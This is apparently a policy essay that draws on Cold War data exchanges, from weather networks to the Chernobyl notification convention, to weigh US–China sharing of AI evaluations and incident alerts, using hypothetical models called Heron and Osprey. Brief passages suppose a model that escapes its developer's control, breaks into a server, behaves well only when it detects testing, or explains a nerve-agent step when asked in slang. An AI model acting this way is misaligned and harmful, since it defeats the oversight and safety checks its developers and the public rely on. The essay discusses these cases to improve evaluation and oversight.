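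Each host country paid for its own centres, which sent one another free copies where they could. *World Data Centers* describes rules under which visitors from any country could use the collections, though outside scientists might have to pay for copying. The data came on paper, microfilm and microcards, which were small photographic reproductions of printed tables. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) reports that a full set of the weather data filled 16,500 microcards and cost about $6,000. The same data would have filled about 10 million computer punch cards weighing some thirty tons, and the cheaper microcards let more countries afford a copy.

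All thirteen fields of research had direct military uses, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Gravity measurements, for example, help to aim long-range missiles. The organisers dealt with this by separating "basic data", such as individual readings, from "final products", such as reports that interpreted them. They argued that a reading had no value without its context, so a country could give it to an enemy and still keep the report secret. The armed forces also had a reason to accept the exchange, because they wanted readings from the other side's territory.

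Staff on both sides counted the items they sent and received. Soviet managers told their superiors at every opportunity that the Soviet Union was getting more than it gave, which helped keep the exchange going. Within three years the centres had received about a million items. Scientists left most of them unused at the time, partly because it was so hard to extract anything from that much paper and film.

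The centres outlasted several crises. In 1982, when relations were very poor, the American and Soviet centres produced a joint catalogue of their data on the Earth's magnetism, according to the International Council for Science's *World Data Center System*. China opened its own set of centres in 1988. By then the centres had largely stopped duplicating all of each other's data, mainly because satellites produced too much to copy. In many cases a centre kept only a record of what data existed and who held it.

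### Weather reports during the Cuban missile crisis

Forecasters need foreign data much sooner than geophysicists do, because a storm that forms over one country may reach another within a day or two. The World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency since 1951, sets common rules for taking readings and sending them abroad. In 1967 it began building the World Weather Watch, which links national weather stations, satellites and computer centres. Each country pays for its own stations and shares their readings in return for everyone else's.

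Poorer countries needed help to take part. The United States gave most of the money for the WMO's own aid programme, and the Soviet Union typically gave about half as much, nearly all of it in equipment and services. The donated equipment also spread the WMO's standards because it already measured in the approved way.

The WMO couldn't force its members to follow its rules. A member could refuse a rule by writing to the secretary-general with its reasons. The Soviet Union, for instance, went on taking readings every two hours when most members thought every three was enough. In 1955 the members divided the rules into a "standard" set, which covered the minimum data needed worldwide, and a "recommended" set, which countries could choose to adopt. Edwards notes that many countries departed even from the standard set for years afterwards.

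Even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Cuban and American weather services continued to exchange routine reports. American forces kept a separate weather network in case a war cut off the civilian one.

Some gaps did have political causes. China, which the WMO excluded from full membership, shared no weather data before 1956. The Soviet Union supplied most of its readings but withheld the locations of some stations near its northern borders. The US Air Force's weather service estimated these locations by checking which positions best fitted several months of weather maps.

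A direct line between Moscow and Washington, nicknamed the "cold line" after the emergency "hot line" between their leaders, was harder to arrange. Under a 1962 agreement, the two countries would exchange ordinary weather data first and weather satellite pictures later. In a 1964 letter to the president, the head of NASA reported that the Soviet side had tried to avoid paying half the cost but gave way when the Americans insisted.

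The line opened in October 1964, but the Soviet Union sent no satellite data until August 1966. An American memo, later declassified by the spy-satellite agency NRO, records a Soviet explanation that Soviet pictures were worse than American ones and might make the exchange look unequal. The memo's writer thought it more likely that the Soviet Union didn't have a working weather satellite yet. Either way, the ordinary data could flow for almost two years because the exchange didn't depend on the pictures.

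The two countries also had to find out whether their instruments agreed. In the 1970s, American and Soviet rockets that measured the upper atmosphere gave results that differed in ways the weather couldn't explain. So in August 1977 a Soviet research ship anchored off the coast of Virginia, and the two sides launched 22 pairs of rockets at the same time through the same air. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, Whelan's study for the US Congress, describes a second comparison in 1978, after which a NASA official said both sides could proceed "with full confidence in each other's data". The laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland would be making much the same kind of comparison if they both ran Heron.

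Partners sometimes failed to deliver. In 1978 the Soviet Union announced that it couldn't provide a satellite it had promised for a year-long study of the world's weather. The United States supplied one of its own instead, at an extra cost of $3.2 million. The Soviet Union still contributed about ten ships for each of the main observing periods.

The network has also survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped sending its weather radar data two weeks before the attack, and some European agencies later withheld data in return. Countries still exchange what the WMO calls "essential" data, according to Eos' *WMO Weathered the Cold War, but Can It Survive Capitalism* (2023). Because the WMO separates essential data from optional data, governments could retaliate without ruining everyone's forecasts.

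A dispute over money came closest to stopping the exchange. By the 1990s, American companies were using free French weather readings to sell forecasts in France, and the French threatened to stop supplying them. The members settled it in 1995 by agreeing which data everyone must share freely and which could carry commercial restrictions. AI developers could raise a similar complaint if a rival used shared test results to advertise against them.

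### Separate satellites for the same distress signal

Cospas-Sarsat is a satellite system that finds ships and aircraft in distress. It began as two systems. The United States, Canada and France were developing one called Sarsat, and the Soviet Union was developing another called Cospas. On 23 November 1979, agencies from the four countries agreed to make them work together.

An emergency beacon transmits on a fixed frequency. As a satellite approaches, it receives a slightly higher frequency, and as it moves away it receives a lower one, just as a siren seems to drop in pitch when an ambulance passes. For a beacon transmitting at 406 megahertz and a satellite approaching it at 6 kilometres a second, the increase is:

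406,000,000 × 6 / 300,000 ≈ 8,100 hertz

The satellite is closest to the beacon when the difference falls to zero, and the speed of the change shows how far the beacon is to one side of the satellite's path. A ground station uses this to calculate the beacon's position and sends the result to a mission control centre, which alerts the local rescue service.

The partners therefore had to agree on very little. A newer type of beacon sends a message of 112 or 144 bits, less than a line of text, that includes a country code and an identification number. If every satellite can pick up that message, it doesn't matter who built the satellite or how. Sharing was also worthwhile because using four satellites instead of two roughly halved the average wait for one to pass overhead.

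Each side paid for its own equipment. The United States provided space on its weather satellites, Canada supplied the devices that relayed the signals, and France supplied processors, according to Salem Press. The Soviet Union based its satellites on a national navigation system (Science Codex, *Sending out an SOS*). This arrangement suited Soviet secrecy about hardware. In the 1960s, NASA's negotiator had complained that the Soviet side ignored any proposal that would expose its hardware to American view (quoted in Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*).

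Relations collapsed when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a month after the agencies signed, and cooperation in space suffered. In 1982 the American government let a general space agreement with Moscow expire as a punishment over Poland, although a White House paper in the Reagan Library later described it as one of the few agreements in which "the balance of benefits was clearly in our favor".

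Cospas-Sarsat continued, and the Soviet Union launched its first satellite on 30 June 1982. That September, the satellite helped rescuers find a small plane that had crashed in Canada. The first Western satellite followed in March 1983. The agencies signed a second agreement in October 1984 and declared the system operational the next year, according to Microwave Journal's *Architecture of the Cospas-Sarsat Global Satellite Distress and Safety System*. The four governments did not sign a formal treaty until 1988, after the system had been helping rescuers for almost six years.

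The search-and-rescue system probably survived partly because it rested on a separate agreement between agencies, including the Soviet merchant marine ministry and the French space agency. A president who wanted to punish Moscow could cancel a prominent space agreement without affecting the system. Ending the cooperation would also have meant explaining to sailors why fewer satellites could pick up their distress signals.

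### Silence after Chernobyl

The Soviet government didn't warn its neighbours when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. When Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident, Soviet officials said they knew of none. The state news agency reported the accident in a few sentences that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

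People inside the Soviet Union had also not received important safety information. In 1983, engineers at another plant had found that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. By 1986 the designers had not corrected the fault at Chernobyl or clearly described the danger in the operating instructions. An international agreement on incident reports would have been little use to foreigners if the designers never passed the report on.

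Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident unusually quickly, on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). A government must report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country. It can tell the countries at risk directly or go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which must pass the warning on at once. Governments pay for their own monitoring.

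The first warning can be short. Under the convention, the state then provides details such as the time, place and type of accident, the facility involved, and the known or assumed cause, but only "as then available to the notifying State" (*Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, text from the Bulgarian Nuclear Regulatory Agency). Officials can send a warning before they understand what went wrong, and add measurements and forecasts later.

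The government of the country where an accident happens still decides whether it must report, and faces no penalty for staying silent. The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may report if they choose. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible, and no country reported an accident.

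The companies that run nuclear power stations set up their own system in May 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow, with regional centres there and in Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Members fund it and send it reports of faults and near misses, which it circulates to other members. It also organises peer reviews, in which engineers from other power stations spend two or three weeks watching how a plant's staff work. The plant's managers get a frank report that the public doesn't see.

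Confidentiality makes it easier for managers to admit mistakes but keeps outsiders from checking whether they fix them. The owner of the Fukushima power station was a WANO member before the 2011 disaster in Japan. After the disaster, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to preparations for severe accidents. WANO began as the Cold War was ending, so its early years provide little evidence about whether such reviews would survive a hostile period.

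### Flying across the border

The Soviet Union took much longer to join the system for civil aviation. It refused to attend the 1944 Chicago conference that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air traffic, navigation and accident investigations. It joined only in 1970, two years after direct flights between Moscow and New York began. Airlines had relied on agreements between individual countries, but these became less convenient as traffic grew.

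Member countries could use different units. Chinese air traffic controllers still assign altitudes in metres, while most of the world uses feet, so pilots consult a conversion table when they cross the border.

The arrangement failed when a military secret was at stake. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet navy recovered the flight recorders, but the government hid them from ICAO's investigators. Russia handed over the tapes in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union did agree in 1985 to connect their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific, so that controllers could ask each other about aircraft they saw off course.

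### Could AI evaluators do the same?

These exchanges tended to last when each side needed the other's data, when sharing it gave the rival little military advantage, when the two systems connected at only a few points, and when technical staff ran the exchanges day to day. AI benchmarks, evaluation protocols and incident reports meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | Benchmarks | Evaluation protocols | Incident reports |
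|---|---|---|---|
| Each side needs the other's data | Unequally, because only some models are open | Yes, to understand the other's scores | Yes, because models cause harm abroad |
| Disclosure helps the rival little | Often false for dangerous abilities | Mostly true | Depends on how much detail the report gives |
| Few points of contact | Hard, because useful comparisons need tasks or shared models | Easy, with a short list of settings | Easy, with a short form |
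| Technical staff can run it | Yes, if their governments allow it | Yes | Partly, because an accident can look like an attack |

Weather forecasters needed foreign data most, because neither superpower could put thermometers all over the other's territory. Soviet officials may still have seen an exchange of satellite pictures as lopsided. An exchange of AI evaluation scores would look similarly lopsided to American officials, because the Maryland laboratory can already test Heron without Chinese help, while the Shanghai laboratory has no such access to the strongest American models.

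The World Weather Watch also became very hard to leave. Edwards argues that most countries now couldn't afford a separate network, so lock-in helps keep rivals cooperating. AI laboratories don't depend on one another in this way. If the Maryland laboratory stopped receiving results from Shanghai, it would know less about Chinese testing, but its own tests would work as well as before.

Both sides have a clearer need for incident reports, since either country's models can cause harm in the other, as Heron did in the invented Ohio break-in. Swedish instruments exposed the Chernobyl accident within about two days by detecting its fallout. AI accidents produce no fallout, so nobody abroad may ever learn that a model escaped its developer's control and was caught. A government is therefore more likely to succeed in hiding an AI accident, and a duty to notify would probably work less well than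 it does for reactors.

Protocols and incident alerts are the easiest to keep narrow. A first alert about Heron could contain a digital fingerprint of the model file, the date, a one-word description of the failure and a contact address. The fingerprint is usually written as 64 characters, so the alert could fit in a text message. Following the nuclear convention, the sender could leave the cause blank until investigators knew more.

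Benchmarks are harder to share in full, but evaluators could exchange catalogues, as the later World Data Centers did. The two laboratories could list which models they had tested, on which subjects, when, and with what tools and budgets. A researcher in Maryland would then know whom to ask about Heron's chemistry results, even if the Shanghai laboratory refused to send the questions.

Engineers needed political permission to exchange data. According to Harper (2010), the cold line for weather data required "high level diplomatic efforts" and arguments about who would gain more, and Soviet scientists couldn't join the geophysical programme until their government's policy changed. Once leaders had given permission, agencies could continue for years without asking again. The US–China channel for AI incidents has permission from both presidents, but so far no technical staff have been publicly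 named.

AI developers would find it difficult to copy WANO's peer reviews. A power station in Ukraine doesn't compete for customers with one in the United States, but DeepSeek and OpenAI sell to some of the same people, and each would fear losing trade secrets to the reviewers. Laboratories that only test models have less to lose, so staff from Shanghai could spend a week in Maryland watching their counterparts run a published test on Heron, and write a private report on anything the protocol left out.

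### What an AI score tells a rival

A serious objection to all these comparisons is that a hacking score, unlike a temperature reading, describes something the other side built and might use as a weapon. If American evaluators shared a hacking score for Osprey, the hypothetical closed American model, Chinese officials would learn how far behind they were.

Weather data had military uses too. Bomber crews needed forecasts of high-altitude winds, and planners wanted to know where the fallout from nuclear weapons would drift. But both sides could use the data, and it didn't reveal how many missiles either had. When an accident risked exposing a military secret, the Soviet government usually covered it up. After anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president admitted the truth only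 in 1992. The two superpowers did measure each other's nuclear explosions in 1988, but by then they had a treaty limit to check.

Scores that measure an AI's dangerous abilities are closer to these military secrets than to weather reports. The organisers of the geophysical year could share raw readings and classify the analysis, but AI evaluators would have to share the scores and keep the raw transcripts secret. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain a working method that anyone can copy, while the final score reveals much less.

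Test results alone can reveal a lot about a model's ability. Suppose the Maryland laboratory reports only which of 50 shared tasks Osprey solved, and the Shanghai laboratory already knows how hard each task is. If the tasks were close to Osprey's ability, the Shanghai laboratory could estimate that ability to within about 100 points either way on the scale that CAISI uses. On that scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of success. American weather officers located the hidden Soviet stations by similar inference. Reporting only whether Osprey was above or below one agreed danger level would reveal less, though sometimes that would be the fact its developer most wanted to hide.

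A narrower exchange would avoid most of this. The two sides could share protocols, results for open-weight models, and short alerts about past incidents. The Shanghai laboratory can download and test an open American model itself, so it would learn little about the model from an American score. It might still learn something about the evaluators, since an unexpectedly high hacking score would suggest that they had found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The two sides could reduce that risk by starting with older models and well-known methods.

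*U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, similarly found that even small projects would raise worries about giving away military technology. Scientists at the office's workshop recommended starting with modest exchanges that had real scientific content and clear limits.

The reply to the objection is therefore good but limited, because it has a drawback that weather forecasters didn't face. They could estimate conditions around a missing station from its neighbours, so a few secret locations in the Arctic did little harm to the forecast. An AI exchange limited to open models would leave out the strongest American systems, and evaluators can't infer what Osprey can do from a score for Heron.

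## Whether separate evaluation systems make AI less safe

A single evaluation system would avoid repeated work and conflicting scores. But a second laboratory with its own questions might notice a danger the first missed. The effect of a split on AI safety depends largely on whether the two sides hear about each other's findings and act on them.

### What a split can cost

Suppose developers release 40 strong open-weight models in a year, and a thorough chemistry test of each takes a laboratory two weeks. If the Shanghai and Maryland laboratories both test all 40, they spend 160 weeks in total. If they split the list and accept each other's results, they need only 80 weeks, or can spend twice as long on each model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues expect shared methods to make evaluation more efficient in this way, because each country could build on the other's results (*In Which Areas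 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

Incompatible scores also make agreements hard to check. Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would publish the weights of a model that could answer more than half of a set of dangerous chemistry questions. Heron scores about 20 percent with one attempt at each question and about 89 percent with ten. Both governments could be honest and still disagree, with China citing the first score as compliance and the United States citing the second as a breach. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, so this problem may be some years away. But the superpowers agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1974 and took fourteen years to reach a joint measurement, which is a good reason to compare AI measurements before there is a treaty to enforce.

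Developers might also choose the bloc whose rules are easier to meet. A company that wants to sell in both blocs gains little from this, since it must satisfy both. The choice matters more in countries such as Kazakhstan, which might accept either bloc's certificate, and for open-weight models, which people everywhere can download once one bloc allows their release. This argument rests more on incentives than on known cases, partly because few governments yet require tests for dangerous abilities, so developers have few such tests to avoid.

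Finally, warnings may not reach the other bloc. In the invented Ohio break-in, nobody had a duty to tell the Chinese government what Heron had done. Separate evaluation systems don't have to cause this problem, but officials who use different definitions and forms have more trouble passing a warning on.

Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, makes a broader case for common standards in Zhu (2026), *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails*. He points out that mobile phones work abroad only because companies agreed on common protocols, and thinks everyone would lose if the United States and China adopted incompatible AI standards. The comparison works better for AI products than for safety tests. A phone is useless abroad if it can't connect to the network, but a Chinese test can still find a real fault in Heron even if no American laboratory uses it.

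### What a second system can add

Different tests can catch different faults. Heron might refuse to discuss nerve agents in English but explain a step when someone asks in Chinese slang. The Shanghai laboratory would be more likely to find this fault, while the Maryland laboratory might be better at finding one that appears only in American business software.

A single world test would also give every developer the same target. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers often put extra effort into scoring well on a hard benchmark, and that this could be useful if the benchmark measures safety. That effort helps only while the score still reflects how dangerous the model is. If two laboratories each test with their own private questions, it is harder for a developer to raise its scores without making the model safer.

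Whoever controlled the only test could also use it against rivals. An American body might add questions that Chinese models tend to fail and call the result a safety finding, and a Chinese body could do the same to American models. With two tests, a developer who suspects unfair treatment can at least point to a second result. Separate systems also keep every country from getting stuck with the same poor test, and let evaluators see whether another approach works better.

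### A model of two tests

Suppose each laboratory misses a dangerous property in 20 percent of the models that have it. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of cases. But some faults are hard for anyone to find, so the misses will probably coincide more often than that. A correlation, ρ, measures how much more, from 0 for independent errors to 1 if both laboratories always miss the same faults:

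chance that both miss = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

If the two laboratories' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the property 12 percent of the time. Among 100 dangerous models, the second laboratory would then find 8 that the first missed, compared with 16 if the errors were independent.

The first laboratory's government benefits only if it learns of those findings and acts on them. If s is the share of findings for which this happens, the government's own miss rate is:

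0.2 − 0.16 × s × (1 − ρ)

| Findings that get through | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Half | 12% | 16% | 20% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Losing half of the findings reduces safety as much as a correlation of 0.5 does. If no findings reach the other side, each side still misses 20 percent, however good the other's test is, and the duplicated work makes neither safer.

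Acting on every warning also stops more safe models from being released. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models. If the errors are independent and a warning from either laboratory stops a release, 19 percent of safe models would be stopped (1 − 0.9²). Among 100 models, five of them dangerous, the second test would on average stop 0.8 more dangerous models and 8.6 more safe ones. That might be justified when testing whether models help with nerve agents, but not when testing for mildly rude answers.

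Officials could reduce this problem by treating a foreign warning as a reason to test again instead of blocking the model at once. In the same example, each side would have to retest only the models that the other side had flagged and its own laboratory had passed, about nine of the 100.

The arithmetic turns against a split if developers can choose their regime. Suppose a pass from either laboratory is enough for a company to publish a model's weights. A dangerous model then gets out whenever at least one laboratory misses the danger:

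| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Dangerous models released, correlation of 0.5 | Safe models stopped, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common laboratory | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Either laboratory alone | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Only both together | 36% | 28% | 1% |

Independent errors therefore improve safety when either laboratory can stop a release, but reduce it when the developer needs to pass only one laboratory's evaluation. For open-weight models, two separate systems could be less safe than one unless each government takes the other's warnings into account before release.

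In this model, a single common test could still match two separate ones if the two sides put the work they saved into improving it. It would need to miss no more than 12 percent of dangerous AI models to match two tests with a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect exchange of findings. If only half of the findings reached the other side, the common test could miss up to 16 percent.

For closed models such as Osprey, there is no second test to catch what the first one missed.

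### How much the errors would overlap

Nobody knows the correlation between Chinese and American tests, but it is unlikely to be close to zero, because evaluators in both countries read the same research and often use the same techniques. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in both laboratories, and both countries' tests would probably miss a fault with a very rare trigger.

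Separately written programs have also proved less independent than software engineers hoped. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers got those parts wrong.

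Evaluators could directly measure how often the two laboratories miss the same faults. A third laboratory could train 50 copies of an open-weight model, each with a different hidden fault, and give them to the laboratories in Shanghai and Maryland. If each missed ten of the faults, independent errors would leave about two that neither had found, and errors with a correlation of 0.5 would leave about six. This would be better than guessing, but 50 copies would give only a rough estimate, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

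The overlap also complicates the case for common procedures. If both laboratories use the same instructions for drawing out a model's abilities, their scores become easier to compare, but a weakness in the instructions will affect both sets of results. They could avoid much of this risk by agreeing on what each report must state while choosing their own questions and techniques.

The share of findings that would reach the other bloc is uncertain too. American evaluators publish some of their results on Chinese models, so Chinese developers can read them. But those developers may not act on a warning, especially one from a body with a duty to compare American AI with that of adversaries. A government may also prefer to keep a finding secret. If Chinese evaluators discovered a way to hijack agents that run on Osprey, Chinese intelligence officers might want to use it, and American officers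 might likewise want to exploit a flaw in Heron. This is a serious weakness in the case for separate systems, because the most dangerous findings could be the least likely to be shared.

### What Chinese and American documents have in common

In 2024, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for subjects that the United States and China could usefully discuss. For *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), they read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, including regulations, standards and company papers. They picked out 430 passages and judged how far the two countries' positions overlapped.

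| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, decisions nobody can explain | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on inputs, pilot projects |

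American and Chinese model evaluations overlapped only moderately. Both countries wanted standardised tests before and after release, but they disagreed about what the tests should cover. American documents dealt with how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute, placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the drafters later removed the reference.

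The documents also differed on outside testers. American documents tended to describe them as a useful independent check, while Chinese documents described them more as a service for companies that couldn't do the testing themselves. This matters for the error model because a laboratory that only helps a developer with its paperwork is less likely to contradict the developer's result.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend discussing different subjects in different forums. Governments would discuss tests for AI abilities that affect national security, and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies such as ISO would handle the reliability and robustness of commercial products. Chinese companies could join an existing industry group on labelling AI-generated content, and scientists could meet unofficially to discuss newer ideas, such as using AI to test other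 AI.

The division is sensible, but the evidence is dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. Chinese guidance has also covered loss of control much more extensively since April 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between documents doesn't show where talks would do the most good. The two countries agreed most on reliability and information for users, but a missed warning would probably do more harm in other areas.

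### Which work rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do deliberate harm. They then applied these questions to four kinds of technical work.

| Work | Example | A risk of sharing it | A way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors see other secrets, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Limit what inspectors can measure and publish the code |
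| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an incident | A country shapes the rules to suit its own companies | Codify methods that both sides already know |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing centre | A partner misuses the computers or tampers with the software | Share general testing software first |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking ability together | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models | Start with subjects such as bias or false claims |

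They judged verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Their example of the danger in sharing evaluation methods is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and made models much better at many tasks. Some developers have since built it into their products. An American evaluator who explained how to get the best hacking performance from Heron might therefore help its developer make Heron better at hacking.

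This assessment rests on reasoning about each kind of work, not on measured losses, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to compare the benefits. Still, their ranking fits the error model fairly well. A shared protocol would help one side understand the other's warning, and verification could help it decide whether to believe the warning. Neither requires the laboratories to use the same questions, so their errors could stay partly independent. But many methods for verifying claims about AI are still immature, and the warnings that matter most may reveal something about a secret test.

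### Who wants what

In the approach that Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, calls "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would each test their own models because their own security requires it, and would exchange some methods and news of emerging threats. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it has none, which pushes both sides to race. Sheehan opposes loosening American chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety work, because a government that treats safety as a concession probably won't do it properly. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says that a formal agreement may be near impossible, but that the two presidents could create room for cooperation by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

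Better methods alone would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an exchange of methods reduced each laboratory's miss rate from 20 to 15 percent. Each government would still miss 15 percent if it never learned what the other side had found in particular models. If the two sides also shared their findings, and the correlation between their misses was 0.5, each government would miss about 9 percent. Parallel testing therefore needs a way to pass on specific warnings, and Sheehan accepts that the approach may prove insufficient.

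Chinese officials and experts want a larger role in writing the rules. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes this as a demand for an equal say in setting AI standards. Xin Qiang, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University, told the state-run Global Times that governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). That concern is reasonable, since the Network has no Chinese members and writes guidance on testing.

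An equal seat would be worth less to other countries if Chinese developers kept publishing so few of their safety results. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests. They give Chinese examples but describe such misuse by Chinese participants as the exception. China could answer that American companies keep their strongest models closed, so a fair arrangement would probably need more disclosure from both sides.

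Senior American officials put technological leadership first. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and in November he rejected worldwide regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent called keeping the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This argument has some merit, because defenders with better models may find and repair software flaws before attackers can use them.

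But a lead doesn't make the leader's own models safe. American agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Heron could break into a server in Ohio even if Osprey were a year ahead. Xin similarly warns that a winner-takes-all race could leave the major powers without basic coordination and safeguards. Leadership and exchange can also coexist. Bessent wants to keep the American lead, but he told an audience in New York that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

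Some American lawmakers and regulators, including the two House committees and the FCC, doubt that tests of Chinese technology can be trusted, and Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust CAISI. This distrust is a much better reason to reject a pass than to ignore a warning, because a warning is easier to check. If the Shanghai laboratory reports that it found nothing dangerous in Heron, the Maryland laboratory would have to repeat the whole search to be sure. But if the Shanghai laboratory reports that Heron explained a particular step in making a nerve agent, the Maryland laboratory can try the same request on its own copy that afternoon. A false warning would waste only a few hours, so the American government would have good reason to check Chinese warnings even if it rejected every Chinese certificate.
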